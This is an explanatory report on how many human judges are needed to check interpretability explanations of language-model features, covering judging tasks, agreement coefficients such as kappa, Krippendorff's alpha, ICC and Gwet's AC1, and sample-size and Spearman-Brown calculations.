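# How many human judges are needed to validate an interpretability explanation

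## What do people judge when they check an interpretability explanation?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. Its findings are often short phrases that each describe what one part responds to, such as "legal language" or "Hebrew". Researchers often ask people to check whether these phrases are right. Papers call these people raters, coders or annotators, and this report uses "judge" for all of them. Published studies usually have few judges, often between one and seven. Whether that is enough depends on what the judges had to do and what the researchers want to conclude from their answers.

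### Features and explanations

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. The simplest way to look inside is to pick one number in such a list, called a neuron, and collect the texts on which it is high. This often fails because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that no short phrase covers, because it responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

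Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network with two layers. The encoder turns the model's neuron values into a longer list, in which training pushes almost every entry to zero. The decoder is trained to rebuild the original values from the few entries that remain. Each entry in the longer list is a feature. Each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of neuron values that the decoder adds in proportion to how active the feature is. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the autoencoder they studied most closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) went up to about 34 million features for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Checking 34 million features by hand is impractical, so any study with human judges uses a sample.

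"Feature" can also mean a single neuron or a channel in an image model, because researchers explain and check all of these in much the same way.

The web page introducing Anthropic's 2023 work *Towards Monosemanticity* lists legal language, DNA sequences and nutrition statements among the things that separate features represent. Suppose the legal language feature is most active on a clause from a lease, a paragraph of a court ruling and the small print of a software licence. A researcher or a language model reads these texts and writes the explanation "legal language".

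In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat an explanation as an approximation, in words, of the rule that links inputs to a feature's activity. A good explanation distinguishes the inputs that activate the feature from those that do not. Their example is a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow for this neuron and "animal" is too broad, even though "animal" is true of every picture that activates it. Similarly, for a feature that is active on contract clauses and court rulings but not on obituaries or physics papers, "contract clauses" would be too narrow and "formal writing" too broad.

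Bricken and colleagues distinguish an explanation's specificity from its sensitivity. If the explanation is that a feature responds to legal text, specificity is high when legal text is usually present while the feature is active, and sensitivity is high when the feature is usually active on legal text. Judges can get a fair idea of specificity from examples where the feature is active. To judge sensitivity, they need legal texts found without looking at the feature first, and Templeton and colleagues report more difficulty in measuring it.

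A feature can also be strongly or weakly active. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activity falls almost entirely on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker activity extends to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A legal-language feature might likewise be weakly active on insurance letters. Whether this weak activity counts against the explanation is a matter of judgement, and judges can consider it only if they are shown weak examples.

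### The tasks

In the simplest task, a judge looks at a feature's examples, with no explanatory phrase attached, and decides whether the feature is interpretable. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used this task to compare two autoencoder designs. Judges saw features in random order without knowing which design each came from, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and chose yes, maybe or no. Judges in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) chose from the same three answers but were asked whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds mostly to one thing. The wording can matter because a feature that is active on both leases and cake recipes is easy to explain but is not monosemantic.

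Other studies replace the three answers with a scale. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) described each feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, judges wrote down what four images share and scored the set from 1 to 4. The survey for *FaCT* (2025) presented 46 collections of images, asked whether each showed a single concept that a person can understand, and told participants that a few seconds per concept was enough. Bricken and colleagues used a rubric of up to 14 points, which adds scores for the judge's confidence, the fit with the most active tokens, the fit with the words the feature makes more likely, and how specific the interpretation is. Scoring with this rubric takes closer study than judging a concept in a few seconds, so a single rating from each method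 is not the same amount of evidence.

A judge may instead be given a written explanation and rate how well it fits. Oikarinen and colleagues say that perhaps the most common check is to have judges do this while looking at the inputs that activate the feature most. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers used five-point scales to rate separately how well explanations fit the inputs that activate a feature and how well they fit its effect on the model's output. For "legal language", the output rating would depend on whether raising the feature makes the model write like a lawyer. Judges who see only strongly active inputs can miss that an explanation is too broad, because "formal writing" fits a page of leases and rulings about as well as "legal language" does.

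Asking judges to mark which inputs contain a concept avoids this problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, gave online workers a phrase and 15 images at a time and had them select the images in which the concept appears. The workers didn't need to know what a neuron is. The researchers then compared the marks with the neuron's actual activity over a sample that included inputs on which it was weak or inactive. With "formal writing", a judge would mark the obituaries too, but the feature would be inactive on them, so the phrase would score lower.

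The odd-one-out task uses no explanatory phrase. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a person five short texts, four that activate a feature and one intruder that activates only other features. A round with three excerpts from contracts, one from a statute and an intruder from a football report would be easy. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and use it to tell activating from non-activating texts, even if the person can't put that meaning into words. They also object that a low score on a phrase-based check may come from either a muddled feature or a clumsy description of a clear one.

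Finally, judges can predict which input activates the feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave judges an explanation and two texts, one that strongly activates the feature and one that is similar in meaning but does not activate it. If the explanation is "legal language," the second text might be a newspaper article about rents. The judges did not know which method had produced the explanation. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), three annotators did an explain-and-predict task in place of a language model, making 450 predictions each, to check whether the model could stand in for people. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used images instead of a written explanation. Participants studied reference images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more.

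### Three claims and what each one samples

Researchers commonly use judges' answers to support three kinds of claim: that a particular explanation is right, that method A gives better explanations than method B, or that a certain kind of person can understand the features. Each kind of claim generalizes beyond the data in a different way, so the number of judges needed depends on the claim.

If we explain our one feature as "legal language", we are predicting how it responds to every text the model could read. The judges see perhaps twenty of those texts, so the sample that matters is the sample of texts. If all twenty are ones that activate the feature most strongly, a tenth judge reads the same leases as the first nine and learns nothing about how the feature responds to parking fines or courtroom dramas. Bricken and colleagues drew examples evenly from eleven bands of activity because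 many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one if people read only their top texts.

An interpretability explanation makes a claim about the model, and human judges are one way to test it. A second judge may catch the first one's mistakes, but sometimes a computer can do the test instead. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues wrote a program that recognises Arabic characters and compared its output with the feature's activity over 40 million tokens. That part of the check needed no human ratings. They point out that a simple program of this kind would be hard to write for, say, text about fantasy games, and the same is probably true of legal language.

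A comparison of methods is meant to hold for features in general. In the study by He and colleagues, three judges worked through 50 features. Another 50 might have ranked the methods differently, and adding judges for the same 50 would not show whether that is so. A judge's strictness matters less if the same judge rates both methods, because it lowers both scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues built their study around such pairs. The claim is still limited by where the features come from. The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons from late layers of two image classifiers, and they warn that some of the weaker methods might do better on earlier layers.

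Testing the claim that people can understand these features requires a sample of people. Zimmermann and colleagues regard interpretability as a human-centred property, so they recruited at least 63 crowd workers for each of nine models and let no one take part twice. Other studies used whoever was available. Paulo and Belrose did the odd-one-out task themselves, and the single judge for Bricken and colleagues was one of the paper's authors. Such people may be excellent at checking an explanation, but they are a poor sample of anyone except interpretability researchers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that the selection of annotators influenced its results, and that a truly random sample of people would probably have varied more.

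Suppose our feature is active only on indemnity clauses, the parts of a contract in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. A lawyer might see that at once, while a careful layperson might see only legal language. Fifty more laypeople would show more precisely what laypeople see, which is useful only if the claim is about laypeople.

### Reliability, validity, panels and overlap

Reliability is the extent to which other judges from the same pool would give the same ratings. If one pair of judges calls the legal-language feature clearly interpretable and the next pair calls it incoherent, the ratings have low reliability, and a conclusion based on them may depend more on which judges took part than on the feature. Validity is the extent to which the ratings measure what the researchers say they measure. Suppose every judge agrees on "legal language", but the feature is really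 active on the word "shall", in both contracts and the King James Bible. The judges' agreement makes the ratings reliable, but the ratings are not a valid measure of what the feature responds to.

A panel is the set of judges whose ratings of the same thing the researchers combine, such as by averaging or majority vote. It can be far smaller than the number of people in the study. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited more than 1,900 participants, but only 30 of them saw any given unit. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five judges for one language model and seven for another, but each feature went to one person, so every panel had one member. "Five judges" in a paper may therefore mean that all five rated each feature or that they divided the features among themselves, with one person rating each.

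Overlap is the part of the material that two or more judges rate independently. *From Input to Output* has full overlap, since both researchers rated the same 40 features without seeing each other's answers. Paulo and Belrose had partial overlap, since a second person rated a smaller set of features. There is no overlap when each feature goes to only one judge. If one judge then says yes more often than the others, that judge may be lenient or may have been given clearer features, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

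## How is agreement between judges measured?

When two judges rate the same features independently, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of features on which they give the same answer. In *From Input to Output*, published in September 2026, two researchers rated from 1 to 5 how plausibly each explanation connected what activates a feature with what the feature does to the model's output. A 4 or 5 counted as a pass. The researchers agreed on whether the explanation passed for 37 of the 40 features, or 92.5%.

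Some of this agreement happens by chance. Two judges who toss coins agree on about half the features. Two judges who each say yes nine times in ten, without looking at the features, agree on 82%, because they both say yes to 81% and both say no to 1%. Most agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance.

### Kappa and alpha

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two judges who label the same items:

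$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the proportion of features on which the judges agree. $P_e$ is the proportion on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to features at random. For yes-or-no ratings, $P_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the proportions of features that judges A and B rate yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

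*From Input to Output* reports a kappa of 0.826 for its pass-or-fail verdicts. This implies a chance agreement of about 0.57, so the researchers' agreement exceeded chance by 0.36 out of a possible 0.43. The researchers also labelled the relation between each feature's inputs and outputs as equivalent (the same concept), shift (different concepts with an identifiable link) or break (no coherent link). They agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.576. Chance agreement is only about 0.29 for these labels because there are three of them. The same 70% agreement on the pass-or-fail verdicts would have given a kappa of about 0.30.

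Plain kappa counts any two different answers as a complete disagreement. That suits labels without an order, but on a five-point scale a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when answers are close. On a five-point scale, linear weights give 75% credit for a one-point gap and 50% for a two-point gap, while quadratic weights give 94% and 75%. The two researchers' plausibility ratings have a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.841, and 92.5% of the ratings are within a point of each other. Weighted kappa also suits the yes, maybe and no answers that several interpretability studies collect.

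Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which can hide disagreements that matter. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a survey of AI models for satellite and map data, the raters' disagreements about how easy the models are to access were all one level apart. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912, and unweighted kappa was lower. If the pass mark had fallen between those two levels, each of these disagreements would have changed a verdict.

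Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges. Each feature's score is the share of pairs of judges who agree. If three judges answer yes, yes and no, one of the three pairs agrees, so the feature scores 1/3. $P_o$ is the average score over all features, and $P_e$ is calculated from how often the judges used each label overall. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, points out that Fleiss' kappa assumes the same number of ratings for every item. This assumption fails when some judges drop out or skip features.

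Krippendorff's alpha allows for gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, writes it in terms of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the items. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For evenly spaced scores, it is the squared difference.

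Krippendorff works through an example with four observers and twelve items, in which 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 if they are ranks, 0.849 if they are evenly spaced scores, and 0.797 if they are quantities with a true zero. Only the distance measure differs between the four calculations, so an alpha reported without it is hard to interpret. One of the twelve items has a single rating, which is dropped because there is no other rating to pair it with. Alpha therefore can't be calculated for a study in which no two judges rate the same item.

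When two judges label every item, alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close but not equal, though James writes that they are equal. They differ because kappa keeps the two judges' answer rates separate and alpha pools them. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers agree on six of ten items, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a kappa of 0.091. Both are near zero because the observers mostly answered no and would have agreed on more than half the items by chance.

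### Intraclass correlations

For scores on a long scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers usually calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. An ordinary correlation isn't enough, because two judges' scores correlate perfectly even if one judge always scores features 20 points below the other.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out the forms that most studies still use. Suppose $k$ judges rate each of $n$ features. The formulas combine four measures of variation, called mean squares:

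- BMS measures how much the features' average scores differ.
- WMS measures how much the scores for the same feature differ.
- JMS measures how much the judges' average scores differ, so it is large when some judges are stricter than others.
- EMS measures the variation left over after allowing for both features and judges.

Which formula applies depends on who rated what, and on whether a difference in strictness counts as disagreement.

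**ICC(1,1)** is for studies in which a different set of judges, drawn at random from a larger pool, rates each feature. Many crowdsourced studies work this way.

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{BMS - WMS}{BMS + (k-1)\,WMS}$$

**ICC(2,1)** is for studies in which the same judges rate every feature and represent a larger pool of possible judges. Differences in strictness between judges count as disagreement, because another judge from the pool might be stricter or more lenient.

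$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{BMS - EMS}{BMS + (k-1)\,EMS + k(JMS - EMS)/n}$$

**ICC(3,1)** is for studies in which the same judges rate every feature and only those judges' ratings are of interest. It ignores differences in how strict the judges are and measures only whether their scores rise and fall together.

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{BMS - EMS}{BMS + (k-1)\,EMS}$$

Shrout and Fleiss apply all of these to the same data, in which four judges score six targets. The judges put the targets in roughly the same order, but one judge's scores average 7.7 and another's 2.5. ICC(1,1) is 0.17, ICC(2,1) is 0.29 and ICC(3,1) is 0.71. Reporting only "the ICC was 0.71" would hide how differently the judges use the scale. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three. The judges have no systematic bias if the values are nearly equal, but they do have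 one if ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1).

If judges divide up the features and the researchers pool the scores, differences in strictness add noise, so ICC(2,1) is the relevant figure. ICC(3,1) is more suitable when each judge rates both methods being compared, since the judge's strictness then cancels out.

The second number in the brackets is the number of judges whose scores the researchers average. ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) measure the reliability of a single judge's scores. ICC(1,4), ICC(2,4) and ICC(3,4) measure the reliability of the average of four judges' scores, and for Shrout and Fleiss's data they are 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91. Averaging raises reliability because some of the judges' errors cancel out.

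The average of many judges' ratings can be much more reliable than a single judge's ratings. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people in one group rated the completeness of six items. ICC(2,1), which measures the reliability of a single judge, was a mediocre 0.51, while ICC(3,k), which measures the reliability of the average, rounded to 1.00. The figure for the average does not show how reliable the ratings would be in a new study with two judges.

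Authors do not always say clearly which form they used. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and ask researchers to specify theirs. Platz, Pedersen and Bobe (2023), in *Feasibility, coverage, and inter-rater reliability of the assessment of therapeutic interaction*, describe a model in which the same two raters assess every session, yet report ICC(1,2). In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, ICC(1,2) is the reliability of the average of two raters' scores when new raters are drawn for each session. The label matters because an ICC(1,2) of 0.60 corresponds to an ICC(1,1) of only 0.43.

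The following table matches coefficients to the tasks that interpretability researchers give their judges.

| Ratings | Who rates | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, pass or fail, unordered labels | Two judges rate every feature | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes, maybe or no; a scale of 1 to 5 | Two judges rate every feature | Weighted kappa |
| Unordered labels | Three or more judges per feature, always the same number | Fleiss' kappa |
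| Any of these | Numbers of judges vary, or ratings are missing | Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that fits the scale |
| Scores from 0 to 100, or a long rubric | Different judges for each feature | ICC(1,1) |
| Scores from 0 to 100, or a long rubric | The same judges rate every feature, and other judges might replace them | ICC(2,1) |
| Scores from 0 to 100, or a long rubric | The same judges rate every feature, and comparisons stay within each judge | ICC(3,1) |

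When a task has a right answer, such as picking the odd one out, researchers can score each judge's accuracy directly, so agreement between judges matters less.

### When almost every answer is yes

Chance-corrected coefficients can give odd results when one answer dominates. One answer often dominates in interpretability research because judges may find most of the features they rate interpretable. For example, two judges might each rate 100 features from one autoencoder and 100 from another. In each set they disagree on ten features, and each judge alone calls five of those ten interpretable.

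| | First autoencoder | Second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 45 |
| Both say no | 0 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

For the first autoencoder, each judge says yes to 95 features, so $P_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.905)/0.095$, or about −0.05. For the second, each judge says yes to half the features, so $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The judges agree on 90% of features in both cases, yet kappa is very different, which statisticians call the kappa paradox, or the prevalence problem.

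The low kappa for the first autoencoder is warranted, because each judge rejects five of the 100 features and they never reject the same one. They therefore agree on 90 features, the fewest possible when each judge rejects five. Their ratings give no evidence that they can agree on which features are uninterpretable.

However, ten rejections are very little evidence, because kappa then depends almost entirely on a handful of features. It would have been 0.16 if the judges had shared one rejection and 0.58 if they had shared three.

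The problem is worse if one judge says yes to every item. Observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the other judge's rate of yes answers, so kappa is exactly 0 as long as the other judge says no at least once. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), one annotator gave the dominant answer to every item in some subsets, and kappa was 0.000. If both judges give the same answer to every item, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, as *ragR* (2026) notes. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* nevertheless reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed about all 14 models. With perfect agreement kappa is either 1 or undefined, so the 0.00 is probably a software convention.

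ICCs have the same weakness, since they depend on real differences between the things rated. In *THERapy–Related InterACTion (THER-I-ACT) in Rehabilitation* (Platz, Seidel and colleagues, 2021), two raters counted different kinds of interaction between therapists and stroke patients. Almost every ICC was above 0.9, but the ICC for one type of negative feedback was 0.00. One rater hardly ever recorded that feedback and the other never did, so they agreed about nearly every session, but their counts barely varied between sessions.

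Kilem Gwet, a statistician, proposed AC1 as a remedy. It has the same structure as kappa but a different term for chance:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{P_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the two judges' rates of yes answers. Gwet assumes that judges are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for the rest, and he takes an even split of answers as a hint that they are guessing a lot. So $\gamma$ is highest, at 0.5, when yes and no are equally common, and it shrinks as one answer takes over. For the first autoencoder $\gamma$ is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

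AC1 has become popular, especially in medicine. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied both coefficients to interviews with 67 patients about personality disorders and encouraged many other researchers to switch to AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations of yes-or-no ratings by several raters in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did, which is useful when samples are small and answers lopsided.

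*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that $\gamma$ is also the probability that two independent judges with the same rate of yes answers disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given percent agreement it rises as the answers become more lopsided. In the paper's example, two judges each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

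The autoencoder example also reveals a problem with AC1. Two judges who say yes to a random 95% of features, without looking at them, would agree on 90.5% on average. This gives an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 for the judges in the table. So judges can get a high AC1 on lopsided ratings without paying any attention to the features. *Move Fast and Mend Things* treats its high AC1 values as signs of strong reliability, but where one annotator gave every item the same rating, they are not evidence that the annotators could tell good items from bad.

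Another proposed remedy, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is even less informative. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains that it depends only on observed agreement ($P_o$). For yes-or-no ratings it equals $2P_o - 1$, so it is 0.80 for both autoencoders and adds no information beyond their 90% agreement.

Choosing another coefficient can't make up for missing evidence about uninterpretable features. It's better to publish the counts in the table above, so that readers can calculate any coefficient, and to pick a sample in which both answers are reasonably common. The sample of 40 features in *From Input to Output* deliberately included low, middle and high automated scores, and its chance agreement implies that the verdicts split roughly 70 to 30. A kappa from such a sample applies only to that mix of features. If 90% of the features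 had passed and the researchers had still agreed on 92.5%, kappa would have been 0.58 instead of 0.826.

### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers describe their coefficient with a word. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), who called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged these bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline. They did not base the bands on any analysis of what goes wrong at different levels of agreement.

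Content analysts, who code texts and media for research, tend to be stricter. In his textbook on content analysis, Krippendorff advises relying on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds are also conventions, but they have the advantage of helping researchers decide whether to use the data, whereas Landis and Koch only label the level of agreement.

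For ICCs, researchers often cite Koo and Li's bands, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* reports as poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. People don't always apply them carefully. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes recordings of acted emotions, credits Koo and Li with different cut-offs, at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75, and calls its single-judge ICC of 0.751 "good", although that would be excellent on the scale it quotes.

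The same result can therefore sound better or worse depending on the scale. *From Input to Output* describes the agreement on relation labels as substantial, but its kappa of 0.576 is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. It is also below the minimum alpha at which Krippendorff would allow even tentative conclusions, and alpha should be very close to kappa here. Vach and Gerke add that Landis and Koch's terms should not be applied to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same ratings.

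A more sensible threshold would depend on what the ratings are for. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, makes this point about kappa. *Reliability of the PEDro scale*, a study of a checklist for rating clinical trials, applies it by requiring an ICC of 0.70 for scores that describe groups of trials and 0.90 for scores that describe a single trial. Similarly, in interpretability, an error in one rating matters less in an average over hundreds of features than in a claim that one particular feature detects deception.

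### How many features must both judges rate?

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample of features, and another sample would give a different value. For two judges, an approximate standard error of kappa is

$$SE = \frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of features that both judges rated. For the pass-or-fail verdicts in *From Input to Output*, $P_o$ is 0.925, $P_e$ is about 0.57 and $N$ is 40, which gives a standard error of about 0.097. The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.64 to 1.0 (the formula goes slightly above 1, which is impossible, so the interval stops there). For the relation labels the standard error is about 0.10 and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.78.

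Both intervals are wide. The one for pass or fail runs from below Krippendorff's 0.667 to perfect agreement, and the one for relation labels runs from fair to substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. The intervals overlap, but that alone does not show that the judges agreed equally well on both tasks. With only 40 features, one more disagreement about pass or fail would have lowered kappa by about 0.06.

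Solving the formula for $N$ shows how many features a more precise estimate would take. For an interval of plus or minus 0.1:

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2 \frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{(1-P_e)^2}$$

An interval of plus or minus 0.1 requires about 140 features for the pass-or-fail verdicts and about 160 for the relation labels. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many features, so plus or minus 0.05 would require more than 550 for the pass-or-fail verdicts.

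The formula is for two judges and is only a rough guide when agreement is near perfect or one answer is rare. With more judges, some widely used packages, including SPSS, give the wrong confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that their variance formula is not valid for this purpose.

Researchers can also plan a test of whether agreement exceeds some minimum, instead of aiming for a certain confidence interval width. They choose the value to rule out, the value they expect, and the power, which is the probability that the test succeeds if the expected value is true. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, took its sample size from a published table, which gave 59 scans for testing kappa against 0.50 with 90% power.

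When two judges give yes-or-no answers and both answers are equally common, the rule behind such tables simplifies to

$$N = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2(1-\kappa_0^2)}{(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)^2}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the value to rule out and $\kappa_1$ the expected value. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. Ruling out a kappa of 0.6 when the true value is 0.8 takes 99 features. If one answer is much more common than the other, it takes more.

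For ICCs, both studies by Platz and colleagues used a rule from a 2004 review by the statistician Mohamed Shoukri and colleagues. They wanted to show that reliability was at least moderate, with an ICC of 0.60, and not as low as 0.20. With two raters, a 5% significance level and 80% power, they needed 27 observations. A standard approximation gives the same number:

$$N = 1 + \frac{2k(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{(k-1)(\ln C)^2}, \qquad C = \frac{1+k\rho_0/(1-\rho_0)}{1+k\rho_1/(1-\rho_1)}$$

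Here $k$ is the number of judges, $\rho_0$ is the ICC to rule out and $\rho_1$ is the expected ICC. With two judges, $\rho_0 = 0.20$ and $\rho_1 = 0.60$, $C$ is 0.375 and $N$ rounds up to 27.

A sample of 27 is enough to tell moderate reliability from almost none, but it is not a general minimum. If the observed single-judge ICC were 0.60, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8. The same formula requires 39 features to tell 0.6 from 0.8, and 117 to tell 0.7 from 0.8. The 39 is much lower than the 99 for kappa because a numerical score carries more information than a yes or no. The rule also assumes that the observations are independent, but the 34 sessions in the 2023 study came from 17 patients with two sessions each. A sample of features with many near-duplicates would have a similar problem.

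When measuring agreement, adding judges is a poor substitute for adding cases. Rosenson, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *The Statin-Associated Muscle Symptom Clinical Index (SAMS-CI)*, had ten physicians use a new scoring sheet on 30 written cases to decide how likely it was that a cholesterol drug had caused a patient's muscle pain. They chose this design because the power of such a study depends mainly on the number of cases. Agreement, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.77, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.85. This is above the customary minimum of 0.7 that they cite, but even with 300 ratings the interval extends below it.

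The interval for kappa in *From Input to Output* accounts for the choice of features but also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of the two researchers. Another pair might agree more or less often, and we can't estimate how much agreement varies between pairs from a single pair, even if they rate thousands of features.

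## How much does each extra judge add?

How much an extra judge makes a panel's average score more accurate depends on how reliable a single judge is and whether the judges make mistakes independently.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose each judge's score is the feature's true score plus an error, where "true score" means only the average score that infinitely many judges from the same pool would give. If we scale the scores so that one judge's scores have a variance of 1 across features, the true scores contribute $r$ of that variance and the errors contribute $1-r$, where $r$ is the single-judge reliability.

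Averaging the scores of $k$ judges leaves the true scores' contribution at $r$. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by $k$. The panel reliability $R$ is the true scores' share of the total:

$$R = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published this formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. Adding a judge has the same effect as adding a set of questions. The formula also converts the ICC for a single judge into the ICC for the average of $k$ judges' ratings. Shrout and Fleiss's four judges had an ICC(2,1) of 0.29, and putting $r = 0.29$ and $k = 4$ into the formula gives 0.62, their ICC(2,4).

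Solving for $k$ gives the number of judges needed for a target reliability:

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

The table rounds the answers up to whole judges.

| Single-judge reliability $r$ | Judges for $R = 0.7$ | Judges for $R = 0.8$ | Judges for $R = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

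The first few judges add the most. When $r$ is 0.4, a second judge raises the reliability from 0.40 to 0.57 and a third raises it to 0.67, but a tenth raises it only from 0.86 to 0.87. Raising the reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 2.25 times as many judges whatever $r$ is, apart from rounding.

Reliability is easier to interpret when converted into points on the rating scale. Suppose judges rate features from 0 to 100, one judge's scores have a standard deviation of 20 across features, and $r$ is 0.4. The error in one judge's score then has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so it is hard to tell whether a feature scored 60 is really better than one scored 45. Averaging the scores of six judges reduces the error's standard deviation to about 6 points. Halving the error takes four times as many judges.

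Here $k$ counts only the judges who rate the same feature, so it is 1 if the judges divide the features among themselves.

### Testing the formula on real ratings

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could consistently apply the US intelligence agencies' written standards for good analysis. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities scored 64 reports about made-up intelligence problems. The researchers then calculated the ICC of the averaged scores for every possible panel of 2 to 14 people and took the mean for each panel size. They also calculated the ICC for all fifteen people together.

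Panels of two had a mean ICC of 0.498. This implies a single-judge reliability of 0.33, from which the formula predicts the rest.

| Judges averaged | ICC in the study | Predicted from the panels of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 | |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.88 |

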